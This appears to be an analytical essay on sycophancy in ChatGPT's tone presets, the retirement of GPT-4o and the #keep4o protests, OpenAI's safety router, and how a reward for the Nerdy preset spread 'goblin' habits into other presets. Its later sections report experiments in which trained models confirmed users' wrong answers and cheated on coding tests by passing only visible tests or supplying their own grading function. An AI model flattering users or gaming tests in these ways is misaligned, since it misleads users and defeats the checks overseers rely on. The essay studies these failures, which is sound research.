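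OpenAI's descriptions of the presets also cover more than style. Candid comes with "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs", and OpenAI recommends it for checking plans where "sugarcoating would get in the way". Friendly is supposed to bring up trade-offs and likely outcomes and occasionally ask a clarifying question. Efficient may include citations. Mentioning a risk changes the content of a reply, and the user who wants to resign might care about that more than about tone.

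The sample replies that OpenAI published for its characteristics settings show how encouragement can take space from advice. In response to a request for tips on preparing for a job interview, the More warmth sample opens with "You've got this" and gives three tips, which are to have a few strong stories, practise aloud and show curiosity about the team. The Less warmth sample gives five, covering company research, practising answers, preparing examples, bringing questions and confirming the logistics. Both replies are 26 words long, so the encouragement leaves less room for advice. The enthusiasm samples differ in the same way. The more enthusiastic one gives three tips and adds that they "will do it", while the less enthusiastic one gives five.

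OpenAI promises that replies stay equally long and complete when users set warmth or enthusiasm to Less, but it doesn't promise this for More. The job interview examples are short, and a real answer would be much longer and might well have room for both warmth and advice. I wouldn't conclude from them that warmer replies generally give users less advice.

### "They read my message an hour ago"

The help page does the same for presets, giving sample replies to nine prompts. The prompt most relevant to concerns about flattery is "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" Each option's sample reply follows.

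| Option | Is the user overthinking? | What does the silence mean? | Suggested next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No direct answer; spiralling a bit is "totally normal" | The brain fills it with theories, "usually unhelpful ones" | None |
| Professional | "yes, you're probably overthinking it" | Not discussed | Let ChatGPT look over the message |
| Friendly | "Probably" | The person may be busy; it is too soon to feel ignored | Set the thought aside |
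| Candid | "Probably, yeah" | "silence = unknown, not negative" | Do something else |
| Quirky | Yes, by implication | "roughly… nothing" | None |
| Efficient | Yes, by implication | Nothing can be concluded without more data | None |
| Cynical | Yes, by implication | Busy, distracted or not in the mood to type | None |

The replies from all seven presets make the same main point, that an hour's silence is no reason to worry. This supports OpenAI's claim. The replies differ most obviously in manner. In Cynical's, the user's imagination is compared to a season of plot twists, and in Quirky's, to a Greek chorus.

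The replies differ less in substance. Efficient takes no position on why the other person hasn't replied, so they could be ignoring the user. Friendly comes closer to ruling that out. Only Cynical's reply mentions that the person may not feel like replying, which is realistic but less comforting. Friendly might leave a very anxious reader slightly more reassured than the evidence justifies.

OpenAI describes the Default personality as "clear and neutral", yet Default's sample reply is the only one that validates the feeling first and never quite answers the question. The Friendly reply begins with "Probably." Going by this prompt alone, a user who switched from Default to Friendly would get a warmer chatbot and a more direct answer.

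The prompt doesn't distinguish warmth from sycophancy. Someone who asks "Am I overthinking this?" half believes that the answer is yes and would like to hear it. The comforting answer is also the sensible one, so a sycophantic reply and a warm but honest one would be much the same. A more revealing prompt would be one where the two replies differ, such as "They read my message an hour ago, so they obviously don't respect me, and I'm going to end the friendship tonight." A sycophantic preset would praise the user's self-respect, while a warm but honest one would suggest waiting until morning.

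None of the nine prompts is like that. Three ask for small computer games, two are factual questions about ants and photosynthesis, and two more ask for ideas for a rainy day and advice before a presentation. Only one other expresses a hope that ChatGPT might have to disappoint: "Could I teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket?" In all seven samples, ChatGPT lets the user down more or less gently. Default starts with "Technically… maybe" and Candid with "Short answer: not really". This is mildly good news about the presets, but flattery would be difficult on this subject and harmless anyway.

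The ant question shows that a playful style can add factual claims. The claim that some ants farm fungi appears in all seven samples, but only Quirky adds that they were doing so while dinosaurs still walked the earth. Cynical adds a joke about houseplants, which can't mislead anyone about ants the way a wrong date could.

### Asking for a chatbot that agrees

OpenAI doesn't describe any of its listed presets as always taking the user's side. The closest is Friendly, which OpenAI says is for people who want "a conversational sounding board" and helps them reach their own decisions. If OpenAI's descriptions are accurate, no preset misses anywhere near as many mistakes as the validating option in the previous section's worked example, which missed nine in ten.

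Custom instructions have no such limits on what a user can request. OpenAI's guide suggests entering a role, tone, format and rules, but the box takes ordinary text, so a user can type "Always support my decisions and don't point out problems." OpenAI doesn't state how far ChatGPT will follow such a request. Its Model Spec discourages sycophancy, which should restrain the model to some extent, but the company has also worked to make ChatGPT follow custom instructions more faithfully. Simo wrote that before GPT‑5.1 a user-defined personality could drift during a conversation, and that users' instructions would now hold over many turns.

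Written instructions can make a chatbot more agreeable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, instructions to be sycophantic doubled a chatbot's tendency to favour arguments on the user's side. A ChatGPT user's own instructions might have less effect than the researchers' did, because OpenAI's system prompt and training also shape ChatGPT's behaviour. But it seems likely that the most sycophantic versions of ChatGPT in use today are ones that users have created with their own instructions.

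This matters to both predictions. A user who types out a request for agreement knows what they have asked for, which is half of what containment requires. Users could also do this before presets existed, so the presets are not responsible for those requests. But presets offer a milder form of the same thing to people who would never write instructions, and those people can judge what they will get only from a label such as Friendly.

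### How many people change the settings

OpenAI has published no figure for the share of users who choose a preset or change a characteristic. Its launch posts, help pages and release notes don't contain one, and neither does Simo's essay, which refers to user research several times without giving a number. The only related figure is that the retired Nerdy preset, one of seven options, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies. That figure doesn't measure how many users chose the preset, and it can't be scaled up to the whole menu. Access probably doesn't limit uptake, since Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* found the characteristics on both a free and a paid account.

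In September 2026, OpenAI said it was changing the default permission on new health connections because more than 70% of people who had connected health data to ChatGPT let it use the data without asking each time. A similar count of warmth settings would be a poor guide to how warm ChatGPT should be by default, even if most people who adjusted the setting had chosen More. People who look for a tone setting are mostly those whom the default doesn't suit, and after a cold release such as GPT‑5.2 most of them will want more warmth, whatever everyone else thinks.

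## GPT-4o, the model users asked to keep

OpenAI has published one usage figure for a warm option in ChatGPT, although that option was an old model, not a preset. GPT‑4o was ChatGPT's default until GPT‑5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. After protests, OpenAI let paying users select GPT‑4o again until February 2026, while everyone else used GPT‑5. For those six months, OpenAI's approach was close to what the containment argument recommends, with a less flattering default for most people and a warmer model for those who chose it.

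The episode is a flawed test of that argument because the two models differed in much more than warmth. A novelist, for example, might have kept GPT‑4o for its editing. OpenAI had also already withdrawn the April 2025 update that made GPT‑4o fawn on users. People who chose GPT‑4o weren't necessarily choosing flattery, so the reasons they gave matter as much as their number.

### Removal without notice

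OpenAI's release notes for 7 August, which Willison quotes, listed eight older models that would retire when GPT‑5 launched. If a user reopened an old GPT‑4o conversation, GPT‑5 would answer. Willison noted that there was no deprecation period, the warning software companies often give before withdrawing a product. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI asked GPT‑4o to write its own eulogy, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

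Some users had treated the list of models as a list of personalities. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, quotes one who had used one older model for coding and another for analysing Lana Del Rey songs, and who didn't want the same model for both. Others missed a particular skill. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit post from a writer who had relied on GPT‑4o for critiques of fiction because it caught irony and symbolism without prompting. The writer complained that GPT‑5 made things up twice in one session and then pretended to have read the story.

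OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT‑4o within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Information Age's *OpenAI changing ChatGPT 5 after user backlash* (2025) reported that on Saturday 9 August, Australian time, chief executive Sam Altman said subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* described GPT‑4o's return as part of a wider retreat, in which OpenAI also let people choose manually between versions of GPT‑5.

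The reversal did not bring GPT‑4o back for people on the free plan. Requiring a subscription helps contain flattery, because nobody ends up on a warm model by accident if they have to pay for it and then find it in a menu. But someone who talks to GPT‑4o every night has more reason to pay than someone who just finds it pleasant, so the requirement probably kept out casual users more effectively than attached ones.

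### What the protesters wrote

The protest gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected every English post with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came to 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all, agreed on ten categories and sorted the posts independently, with close agreement. Wu gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, and had a language model sort them by the reasons and demands they contained. (The model was GPT‑4o mini, a small sibling of the one at issue.)

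In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit. They trained a program to pick out recurring topics and had a language model label each post. In the week after GPT‑5's launch, 1,332 posts complained about the new model, the removal of the old one or missing conversations.

The samples and categories differ, so the percentages below are comparable only in a rough way.

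| | Lai | Wu | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,482 on X | 57,419 on X with a clear meaning | 4,898 on Reddit |
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 7–14 August 2025 |
| Emotional attachment or support | 27% | 15% (37% of posts that give a reason) | At least 30.5% of the 1,332 complaints |
| Work, study or creative use | 13% | 5% (11% of posts that give a reason) | No separate figure |
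| Loss of choice or control | 5% in explicit terms | 12% on users' rights (29% of posts that give a reason) | 11%, together with anger at GPT‑4o's removal |

Attachment is the most common theme in Lai's posts and the most common reason in Wu's. On Reddit, though, Dai and colleagues counted 552 posts about GPT‑4o's removal and the loss of control, compared with 406 complaints that they could tie to emotional engagement. Lai could categorize only 611 of the 1,482 posts because many were slogans. Of those 611, about two-thirds described attachment and nearly a third described relying on the model for work. One user called GPT‑4o a partner in a creative business and said its disappearance without notice had hurt that business. Others had named the model and grieved for it. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," because GPT‑5 in the same window seemed like somebody else.

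These are shares of posts, not people. The accounts in Lai's sample averaged about four posts each, and those in Wu's nearly ten, so a few hundred frequent posters could shift every figure in the table. Wu's checks on the computer's sorting are also unfinished. So far, one person has recoded a sample of 200 posts, checking only the reasons.

Dai and colleagues compare their 30.5% with an estimate that under 2% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional matters. They take the gap as evidence that emotional use matters to people far more than its share of traffic suggests. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that 30% of the people who wanted GPT‑4o were emotionally dependent on it. People post when they have strong feelings, and those who used the model for tasks like spreadsheets had less to write about.

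In the same study, Dai and colleagues separated posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist from posts about using it as a companion, and found little overlap. Of the companionship posts, 6.6% also complained that the model had recently got worse, compared with 1.0% of the therapy posts. People who rely on ChatGPT for their mental health may care less which model answers, or may complain less in public. Either way, a protest over one model is a poor guide to how many people use ChatGPT for this purpose.

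Lai also tested whether losing the choice made people angrier than losing the model. A program scored each post for language about lost choice, from none to overtly coercive words such as "forced", and checked whether the post also framed the matter as one of rights. Of the 31 posts with coercive language, 16 used rights framing, against about 15% of the rest. Language of grief and friendship was no more common in those 31 posts than elsewhere. Lai reads this as a sign that taking away the option turned private sadness into a collective demand. Lai acknowledges that the sample of 31 is tiny. The two measures also overlap in meaning, because a person who writes that OpenAI forced a model on them is already close to complaining about rights.

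Wu classified only 2.3% of the protesters' posts as being about alternatives, such as switching to another company's chatbot. Lai's explanation is that people who believed "Rui" existed in GPT‑4o itself could not imagine moving him elsewhere. If so, the attached users had the least influence over a company's conduct, because they could complain but couldn't imagine leaving.

### A warmer GPT‑5 and the end of GPT‑4o

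OpenAI spent the autumn trying to make its newer models good enough to replace GPT‑4o. GPT‑5.1 arrived in November 2025 with a warmer default, and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm followed in December. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI rewrote the default personality of GPT‑5.2 Instant, the version that answers without long deliberation, to make it more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

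On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT‑4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said it had brought the model back because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move their work, particularly creative brainstorming, and preferred GPT‑4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI said their feedback had shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, and offered them "base styles and tones like Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm as a substitute for the old model.

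It gave two reasons for the timing. The improvements were in place, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day.

Of the 800 million users Simo had reported in November, 0.1% is 800,000 people. OpenAI didn't specify whether the base was daily or weekly users. If it included people on the free plan, who could not select GPT‑4o, the share among those who could was much higher. If, hypothetically, one in twenty users subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. A daily count also leaves out most people who used GPT‑4o only once a week.

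Even so, the number is small, which supports the containment argument as far as average sycophancy is concerned. If GPT‑4o and GPT‑5 had the sycophancy levels of the old and new defaults in the earlier worked example, 0.5 and 0.2, keeping GPT‑4o available to 0.1% of users would raise the average from 0.2 to 0.2003. Any harm fell on a group too small to noticeably change the average.

It is harder to tell how many people left GPT‑4o because they liked its successor. Some may have lost track of it. In one of the Reddit posts paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, a user complains that the setting for older models was hard to find. Those who stayed with GPT‑4o were still unhappy. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune on a second revolt, in part over the new model's comparatively cold personality. Wu found that posting reached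 its highest level of the period around 13 February. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT‑4o, 28% said that nothing equivalent existed.

A preset could satisfy users who wanted friendlier wording, but it did little for those who wanted the same chatbot they had talked to the year before. OpenAI also kept changing the models' underlying tone. On 10 February, three days before withdrawing GPT‑4o, it updated GPT‑5.2 Instant again, this time to sound more measured and grounded. On 11 March it withdrew GPT‑5.1, one of the two models it said had been shaped by feedback about GPT‑4o, and moved existing conversations to newer models.

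OpenAI learned to give more warning before retiring models. It removed GPT‑4o with no notice in August 2025, and again in 2026 with 15 days' notice. In May 2026 it announced further retirements, with 30 days' notice for GPT‑4.5 and 90 for the reasoning model o3.

According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT‑4o would remain available outside ChatGPT through the API, which developers use to connect their own programs to OpenAI's models. But Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API entry that tracked the version in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left in the API dates from November 2024. A user who knew how to set up API access could therefore still use a version of GPT‑4o, but not the one they had been talking to in ChatGPT.

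### When the chosen model doesn't answer

Subscribers who selected GPT‑4o did not always get it. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected", as quoted by Wu. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it replies. According to The Decoder, OpenAI presented this change as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress".

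By late September, GPT‑4o users had noticed replies that didn't sound like GPT‑4o. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router, a program that decides which model will answer. Turley said it was triggered by "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The router switched models for single messages, and only temporarily. ChatGPT would tell users which model was in use if they asked.

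TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found that subscribers could not turn the router off and had no clear sign of when it had acted. One user described the menu of models as theatre and argued that adults should choose a model to fit their own tolerance for risk. In a fifth of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, users asked OpenAI to stop interfering with the model's behaviour through routing, safety mechanisms or similar changes. In those posts, users most often added that the substitute was not as good as the original.

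OpenAI kept the arrangement but adjusted it within a week. On 3 October it announced that it had trained GPT‑5 Instant, with advice from mental health experts, to recognise distress, calm a conversation and point people to crisis services. OpenAI said the model now matched its slower reasoning model at handling such messages. If a user had selected a model without extended reasoning, such as GPT‑4o, and showed signs of acute distress, OpenAI would switch the conversation to GPT‑5 Instant.

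Later that month OpenAI also added a section to its Model Spec discouraging language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, even when they regard it as a companion. The section is at the "root" level, which no user or developer instruction can override, so no preset can either. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and doesn't prove that they behave that way.

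### What a router does to containment

Containment depends on people getting the tone they picked. A router can override that choice, which helps in one respect. The entrenchment argument is most worrying for people in distress who settle on a validating chatbot, and a router can send their messages to a different model at their worst moments.

How much it helps depends on how many of the right messages it catches. Using the levels from the worked example again, let c be the share of replies needing a correction that the router passes from GPT‑4o, at 0.5, to GPT‑5, at 0.2. The user's overall level is then

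0.5 × (1 − c) + 0.2 × c = 0.5 − 0.3c

If the router catches half of the relevant messages, the level falls to 0.35. For the hypothetical validating option, which missed nine corrections in ten, the same calculation gives 0.9 − 0.7c, so the router would have to catch about 57% of the relevant messages to return that user to the old default's level.

The router probably won't catch that many mistakes, because it looks for emotion and many mistakes come without any. The founder who was testing ChatGPT with terrible business ideas wasn't upset. The user who wants to resign on Friday sounds fed up, which might trigger the router, but a cheerful message with the same wrong sum would go straight to the chosen model. A router protects visibly suffering people from a chatbot that fails them, but it does much less about steady agreement with people who feel fine.

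Widening the trigger catches more people in trouble, but it also overrides the choice of many more who are not. Suppose GPT‑4o receives 10,000 messages, including 100 from people in acute distress and 2,000 from others discussing their feelings in an ordinary way. The numbers and the two routers are invented.

| | Distress messages rerouted | Ordinary emotional messages rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | 60 of 100 | 100 of 2,000 |
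| Wide trigger | 95 of 100 | 1,600 of 2,000 |

The wide trigger catches 35 more messages from people in distress but also overrides 1,500 more from people who are all right, or about 43 for each one gained. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an override disturbs the user. If it only changes the tone slightly, 43 is acceptable. But some of Lai's protesters compared a change of model to meeting a new person, and for them that change would come in the middle of a conversation about something that mattered.

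The router also makes it harder to meet the condition that people choose knowingly. Someone who selects GPT‑4o, or Friendly, can form a view of it over weeks of use, but if another model has been answering the emotional messages, that view is partly about the wrong model. Users can't realistically ask which model is active after every reply. Usage figures are also harder to interpret, because people who selected GPT‑4o every day did not always receive its replies.

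A company with a router may also feel freer to offer warm options, because the router is a second safeguard. In its January notice, OpenAI promised to expand adults' choice "within appropriate safeguards". That would be reasonable if the router were reliable, but OpenAI's October announcement didn't include a figure for how often the router misses people in distress, and outsiders can't calculate c without one.

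### The case for keeping GPT‑4o and the case against

The protesters' argument begins with autonomy. They were adults, many of them were paying, and they had found a tool that suited them. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote in a post that Lai quotes. They had also learned the model's quirks and built routines around its answers, and the company could wipe out that work overnight. Someone who had used GPT‑4o only to draft marketing copy, and never thought of it as a friend, could make this part of the case too.

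A separate argument for keeping GPT‑4o is that it comforts people. Some of Lai's protesters credited it with easing their anxiety or depression. In posts like those Dai and colleagues describe, users point out that therapy is expensive and that a good therapist can be hard to find. For someone who has tried and failed to get therapy, the realistic alternative to a warm chatbot may be nobody at all, and a cooler model's advice to seek professional help is of little use.

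The argument from disability resembles the one about work but has higher stakes. A person who finds conversation or writing difficult may have spent months working out how to communicate with one model, and a change of model takes away an aid they rely on for other things. Wu groups appeals to accessibility with other arguments about the public good, which together appear in a quarter of the posts that give a reason, so there is no separate figure for disability.

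Many protesters also resented how others described them. About 13% of the posts that made a demand in Wu's collection objected to portrayals of GPT‑4o's users as addicts, deluded people or fake accounts. OpenAI's staff did not always help. In November 2025 one employee posted, and later deleted, a message calling the model "insufficiently aligned" and expressing hope that it would die soon.

That crude remark had a serious argument behind it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o because it was too agreeable, and in August it said GPT‑5 improved on the older model partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". On this view, the people who most wanted GPT‑4o included those it served worst, so their wish to keep it doesn't prove that it was good for them. A person in crisis is badly placed to judge whether a reply is kind or merely pleasing. Dai and colleagues found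 that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for therapy, both began to rise soon after GPT‑4o's release in May 2024. They don't claim that the model caused the rise, and other features, such as memory, arrived at about the same time.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that users' attachment to a model tuned for emotional attunement is itself a safety problem, because it can lead them to oppose the model's retirement. The paper's background section leans toward interpreting #keep4o as grief rather than a rational assessment of what users had lost.

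On its own, that reading is too convenient, because it treats every protest as a symptom when people with good reasons to keep GPT‑4o would also have protested. Lai's figures suggest that many had practical reasons. To find out which side is right about comfort, researchers would need to know how attached users fared after the model was retired, such as whether they slept better, saw more of their friends or got worse. Wu's collection ends about six weeks after the retirement and includes only what people chose to post.

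The safety argument is also a reason to retire a model gradually, which OpenAI mostly ignored in August 2025. If some users really were dependent on GPT‑4o, removing it without warning was the riskiest way to end the relationship. People who worry about attachment therefore have more reason than anyone to want a long notice period, with support for users during it. On this point, at least, the protesters and the safety advocates should have agreed.

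In its January notice, OpenAI attributed the retirement to low use, better replacements and the wish to concentrate on the models most people use, not to safety. The protesters were therefore arguing against a commercial decision, while the router, which OpenAI had justified on safety grounds, was already choosing the model for many of their most sensitive conversations.

### Teenagers and the tone menu

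The autonomy argument is about adults, and OpenAI treats people under 18 differently. On 18 December 2025, a day before it released the warmth and enthusiasm controls, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec. Under these principles, ChatGPT should set clearer boundaries, do more to encourage teenagers to seek support from people offline, and refuse violent or sexualised immersive role-play. When it detects a credible risk, it should bring in parents, guardians or professionals. By the end of January 2026, OpenAI had also rolled out a system in most markets that tries to predict whether a user is under 18.

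OpenAI's help page about personalities lists no age limit, which suggests that a 15-year-old can choose Friendly like anyone else, but the page doesn't confirm this. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* doesn't list tone among the settings parents can change on a linked account, which are quiet hours, voice mode, memory, image generation and the use of conversations for training.

Turning memory off works indirectly, by stopping ChatGPT from storing, for example, a child's request never to hear criticism. The child might still be able to set warmth to More. OpenAI's published summary of its principles for teenagers covers dangerous content, boundaries and outside help, but doesn't mention a chatbot that agrees too readily about a quarrel with a friend.

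## The Nerdy preset and its effect on users who had not chosen it

A company can limit flattery to the users who ask for it only if behaviour trained for one preset stays in that preset. The best-documented case in which this failed is ChatGPT's Nerdy preset, though the habit that spread was harmless. ChatGPT's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors, even with people who had never selected Nerdy. OpenAI traced the habit to its own training and published an account, *Where the goblins came from*, at the end of April 2026.

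### How OpenAI found the cause

The investigation began after users complained that GPT‑5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It has published no comparable figure for overfamiliarity, which is closer to sycophancy and much harder to measure.

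Mentions of goblins increased with GPT‑5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reported complaints that the word appeared in "almost every conversation", and Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "ovens are filthy little goblins". This time OpenAI checked which settings the mentions came from. The Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

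On those figures, goblins appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy replies as in other replies. If a million replies contained 3,000 mentions of goblins (an invented total), the 25,000 Nerdy replies would contain 2,000 of them, or one for every 12 or 13 replies. The other 975,000 would contain 1,000, or one for every 975.

The remaining third doesn't prove that the habit had spread, since people also ask ChatGPT about fantasy novels. In November, total mentions were 2.75 times their earlier level. If Nerdy already accounted for 66.7% of them, mentions in other replies would have been only 0.92 times the earlier total, and Nerdy alone could explain the whole rise.

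The better evidence comes from training. OpenAI had created a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style, and it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies to the same task with and without creature words. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, though this figure doesn't measure how much higher. OpenAI then tracked creature mentions over the course of training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with the Nerdy prompt and without it.

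An equal relative rise still leaves a large absolute gap. If goblin mentions doubled for everyone in the example above, Nerdy users would go from 8 per hundred replies to 16, and everyone else from about one per thousand to two. Few people in the second group would notice. The LessWrong post *Goblin mode 24 hours later* is consistent with this. It reports goblin mentions in traffic from LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, but none in about an hour of putting simple questions to GPT models.

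### What the 2.5% figure measures

OpenAI reports the 2.5% figure alongside its analysis of GPT‑5.4. The figure is a share of replies, so the share of users who chose Nerdy could be lower or higher. They would make up about 0.8% of users if they sent three times as many messages as other people, and about 7% if they sent a third as many.

The figure also leaves out Friendly, Candid and the other options, as well as changes to warmth and enthusiasm. At least one reply in forty therefore came from a user who had moved away from the default. The figure doesn't show how many people chose a warm option, because someone who likes Nerdy's jokes about the scientific method isn't necessarily looking for reassurance.

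### How a reward for one preset reached the others

The Nerdy prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and the reward scored how well replies matched that style. Replies that mentioned a creature tended to score higher, so training made similar replies more likely.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the presets share one set of weights, so the habit of mentioning goblins could spread to Candid or the default. The model could have learned to mention goblins only after the Nerdy prompt, but the reward did not penalise it for mentioning them elsewhere.

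Mentions of goblins also spread through training data, because earlier models write some of the sample answers that OpenAI uses to tune new ones. Once they were common in the models' replies, some ended up in these samples, and the next model learned them as an ordinary way of writing. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT‑5.5's training data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

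OpenAI doesn't estimate how much each path contributed or report training a version of the model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the direct test. Something else in training could have favoured creatures under every prompt, and OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before November. OpenAI is suitably cautious in concluding that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy.

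### Why removing the preset was not enough

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. Mentions of creatures in GPT‑5.4 Thinking dropped when the preset disappeared. But GPT‑5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT‑5.4 did. This is the clearest sign that the habit had spread beyond the preset, because ChatGPT never offered Nerdy with GPT‑5.5.

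OpenAI resorted to a written instruction in Codex. Mother Jones printed the instruction, which banned talk of goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. It suppressed the habit but did not remove it from the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that let Codex users delete the instruction and bring back the goblin references.

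If a validating preset had spread in the same way, withdrawing it would not have fixed the default personality. The company would have had to remove the undeserved agreement from its training data. That is harder than removing "goblin", because a text search can find every instance of a word, but someone has to judge whether each user's plan was any good to find the replies that wrongly endorsed one.

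### Whether agreement spreads as goblins did

OpenAI has not reported that training Friendly, or any other preset, made the default more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a way of responding to what a user believes, so it could spread quite differently from a word like "goblin". Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained small open models to show a behaviour under one system prompt, then tested them under others. One of the training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

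To teach the models to mention goblins, the researchers trained them on replies that always included the word. To teach sycophancy, they used 1,000 examples in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praises and confirms the answer. They then tested the models with users' wrong answers and counted how often the models confirmed them. They also taught the models to write code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The table gives averages over three training prompts.

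| Behaviour taught under one prompt | Rate under that prompt | Rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Writing code that passes only the visible tests | 78.0% | 27.0% |
| Confirming a wrong answer | 67.1% | 46.1% |

The goblins look well contained here, since they were 160 times as frequent under the training prompt as elsewhere, but a ratio of 78 in ChatGPT still led to complaints. Agreement with wrong answers was far less tied to its prompt. However, the comparison includes no untrained model. Small models often confirm wrong sums, so some of the 46.1% may have been present before training.

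The models trained only on examples in which users were right and deserved praise, but they went on to praise users who were wrong. A warm preset trained on honest encouragement could develop the same fault, although a company, unlike this experiment, would presumably also include examples in which the user needs correcting.

Zhao and colleagues taught these behaviours with sample answers, while the Nerdy reward worked through reinforcement learning. They also tested reinforcement learning, using coding problems on which a model could cheat by supplying its own grading function. The untrained model never cheated. After training under a prompt for an expert programmer, it cheated in 49.8% of replies under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to, so the cheating spread fully to the second prompt.

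### Which presets would leak most

The researchers explain the differences by a default persona, the helpful assistant a model plays when given no role, which also influences its behaviour in other roles. They think training under a prompt that puts the model in a similar state changes this shared persona, so the behaviour spreads, while training under a very different prompt has a more local effect. Across 120 trained models, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before training. The greater the distance, the less the behaviour spread beyond its prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

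They then deliberately moved a prompt closer to the default by training a model, on ordinary web text, to answer under the Nerdy sentence as it would with no prompt. They taught it the target behaviours only afterwards. The gap between the rate of agreeing with wrong answers under the Nerdy sentence and the rate elsewhere shrank from 26.0 percentage points to 5.6. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 61.9 points to 51.3.

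If this holds for ChatGPT, the presets least like the default are safer. Friendly differs from the default mainly by being warmer, so its habits would be more likely to spread to the default than those of Nerdy or Cynical. But Candid and Professional may also be close to the default, and they might spread frankness. The net effect on someone who never opens the settings could therefore be good or bad.

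Sycophancy also spreads easily between subjects. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to give sycophantic legal or medical advice, then asked them about finance, security and sport. The models were about as sycophantic on the new subjects as on the one they had been trained on. Dangerous advice spread less evenly. Updating only the last three of the layers through which a model processes text limited the spread of dangerous advice, but made almost no difference to sycophancy. The researchers didn't vary the system prompt, so the result is evidence about what happens within a preset, where a model that learns to agree with people about their relationships may also agree with them about their savings.

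Developers have ways of limiting a behaviour to one prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under a generic "helpful assistant" prompt, while penalising it for changing its replies under the default prompt. Goblins then appeared in 4.5% of replies under other prompts, compared with 39.4% without the penalty, and remained common under the training prompt. They did not test the penalty on sycophancy. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a method that ties a trait to a special label that users can't reproduce by typing. It worked on some unwanted habits but failed on greatest common divisor problems, where models trained with it agreed with wrong answers more often than models trained with an earlier method.

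### Measuring transfer of sycophancy

When OpenAI made GPT‑5's default warmer in August 2025, it said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. To check for transfer, OpenAI could run such a test under the default prompt before and after it trains Friendly. It would also need to test a copy of the model given the same training without Friendly's reward, because the default can change for other reasons. The test should use questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion, like the savings sum.

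OpenAI would need only about 6,500 replies from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed corrections from 20% to 22%, at the usual 5% significance level. Users would probably never notice that rise themselves. They spotted the goblins because the word was odd, but an extra two missed corrections in a hundred would look like ordinary replies.

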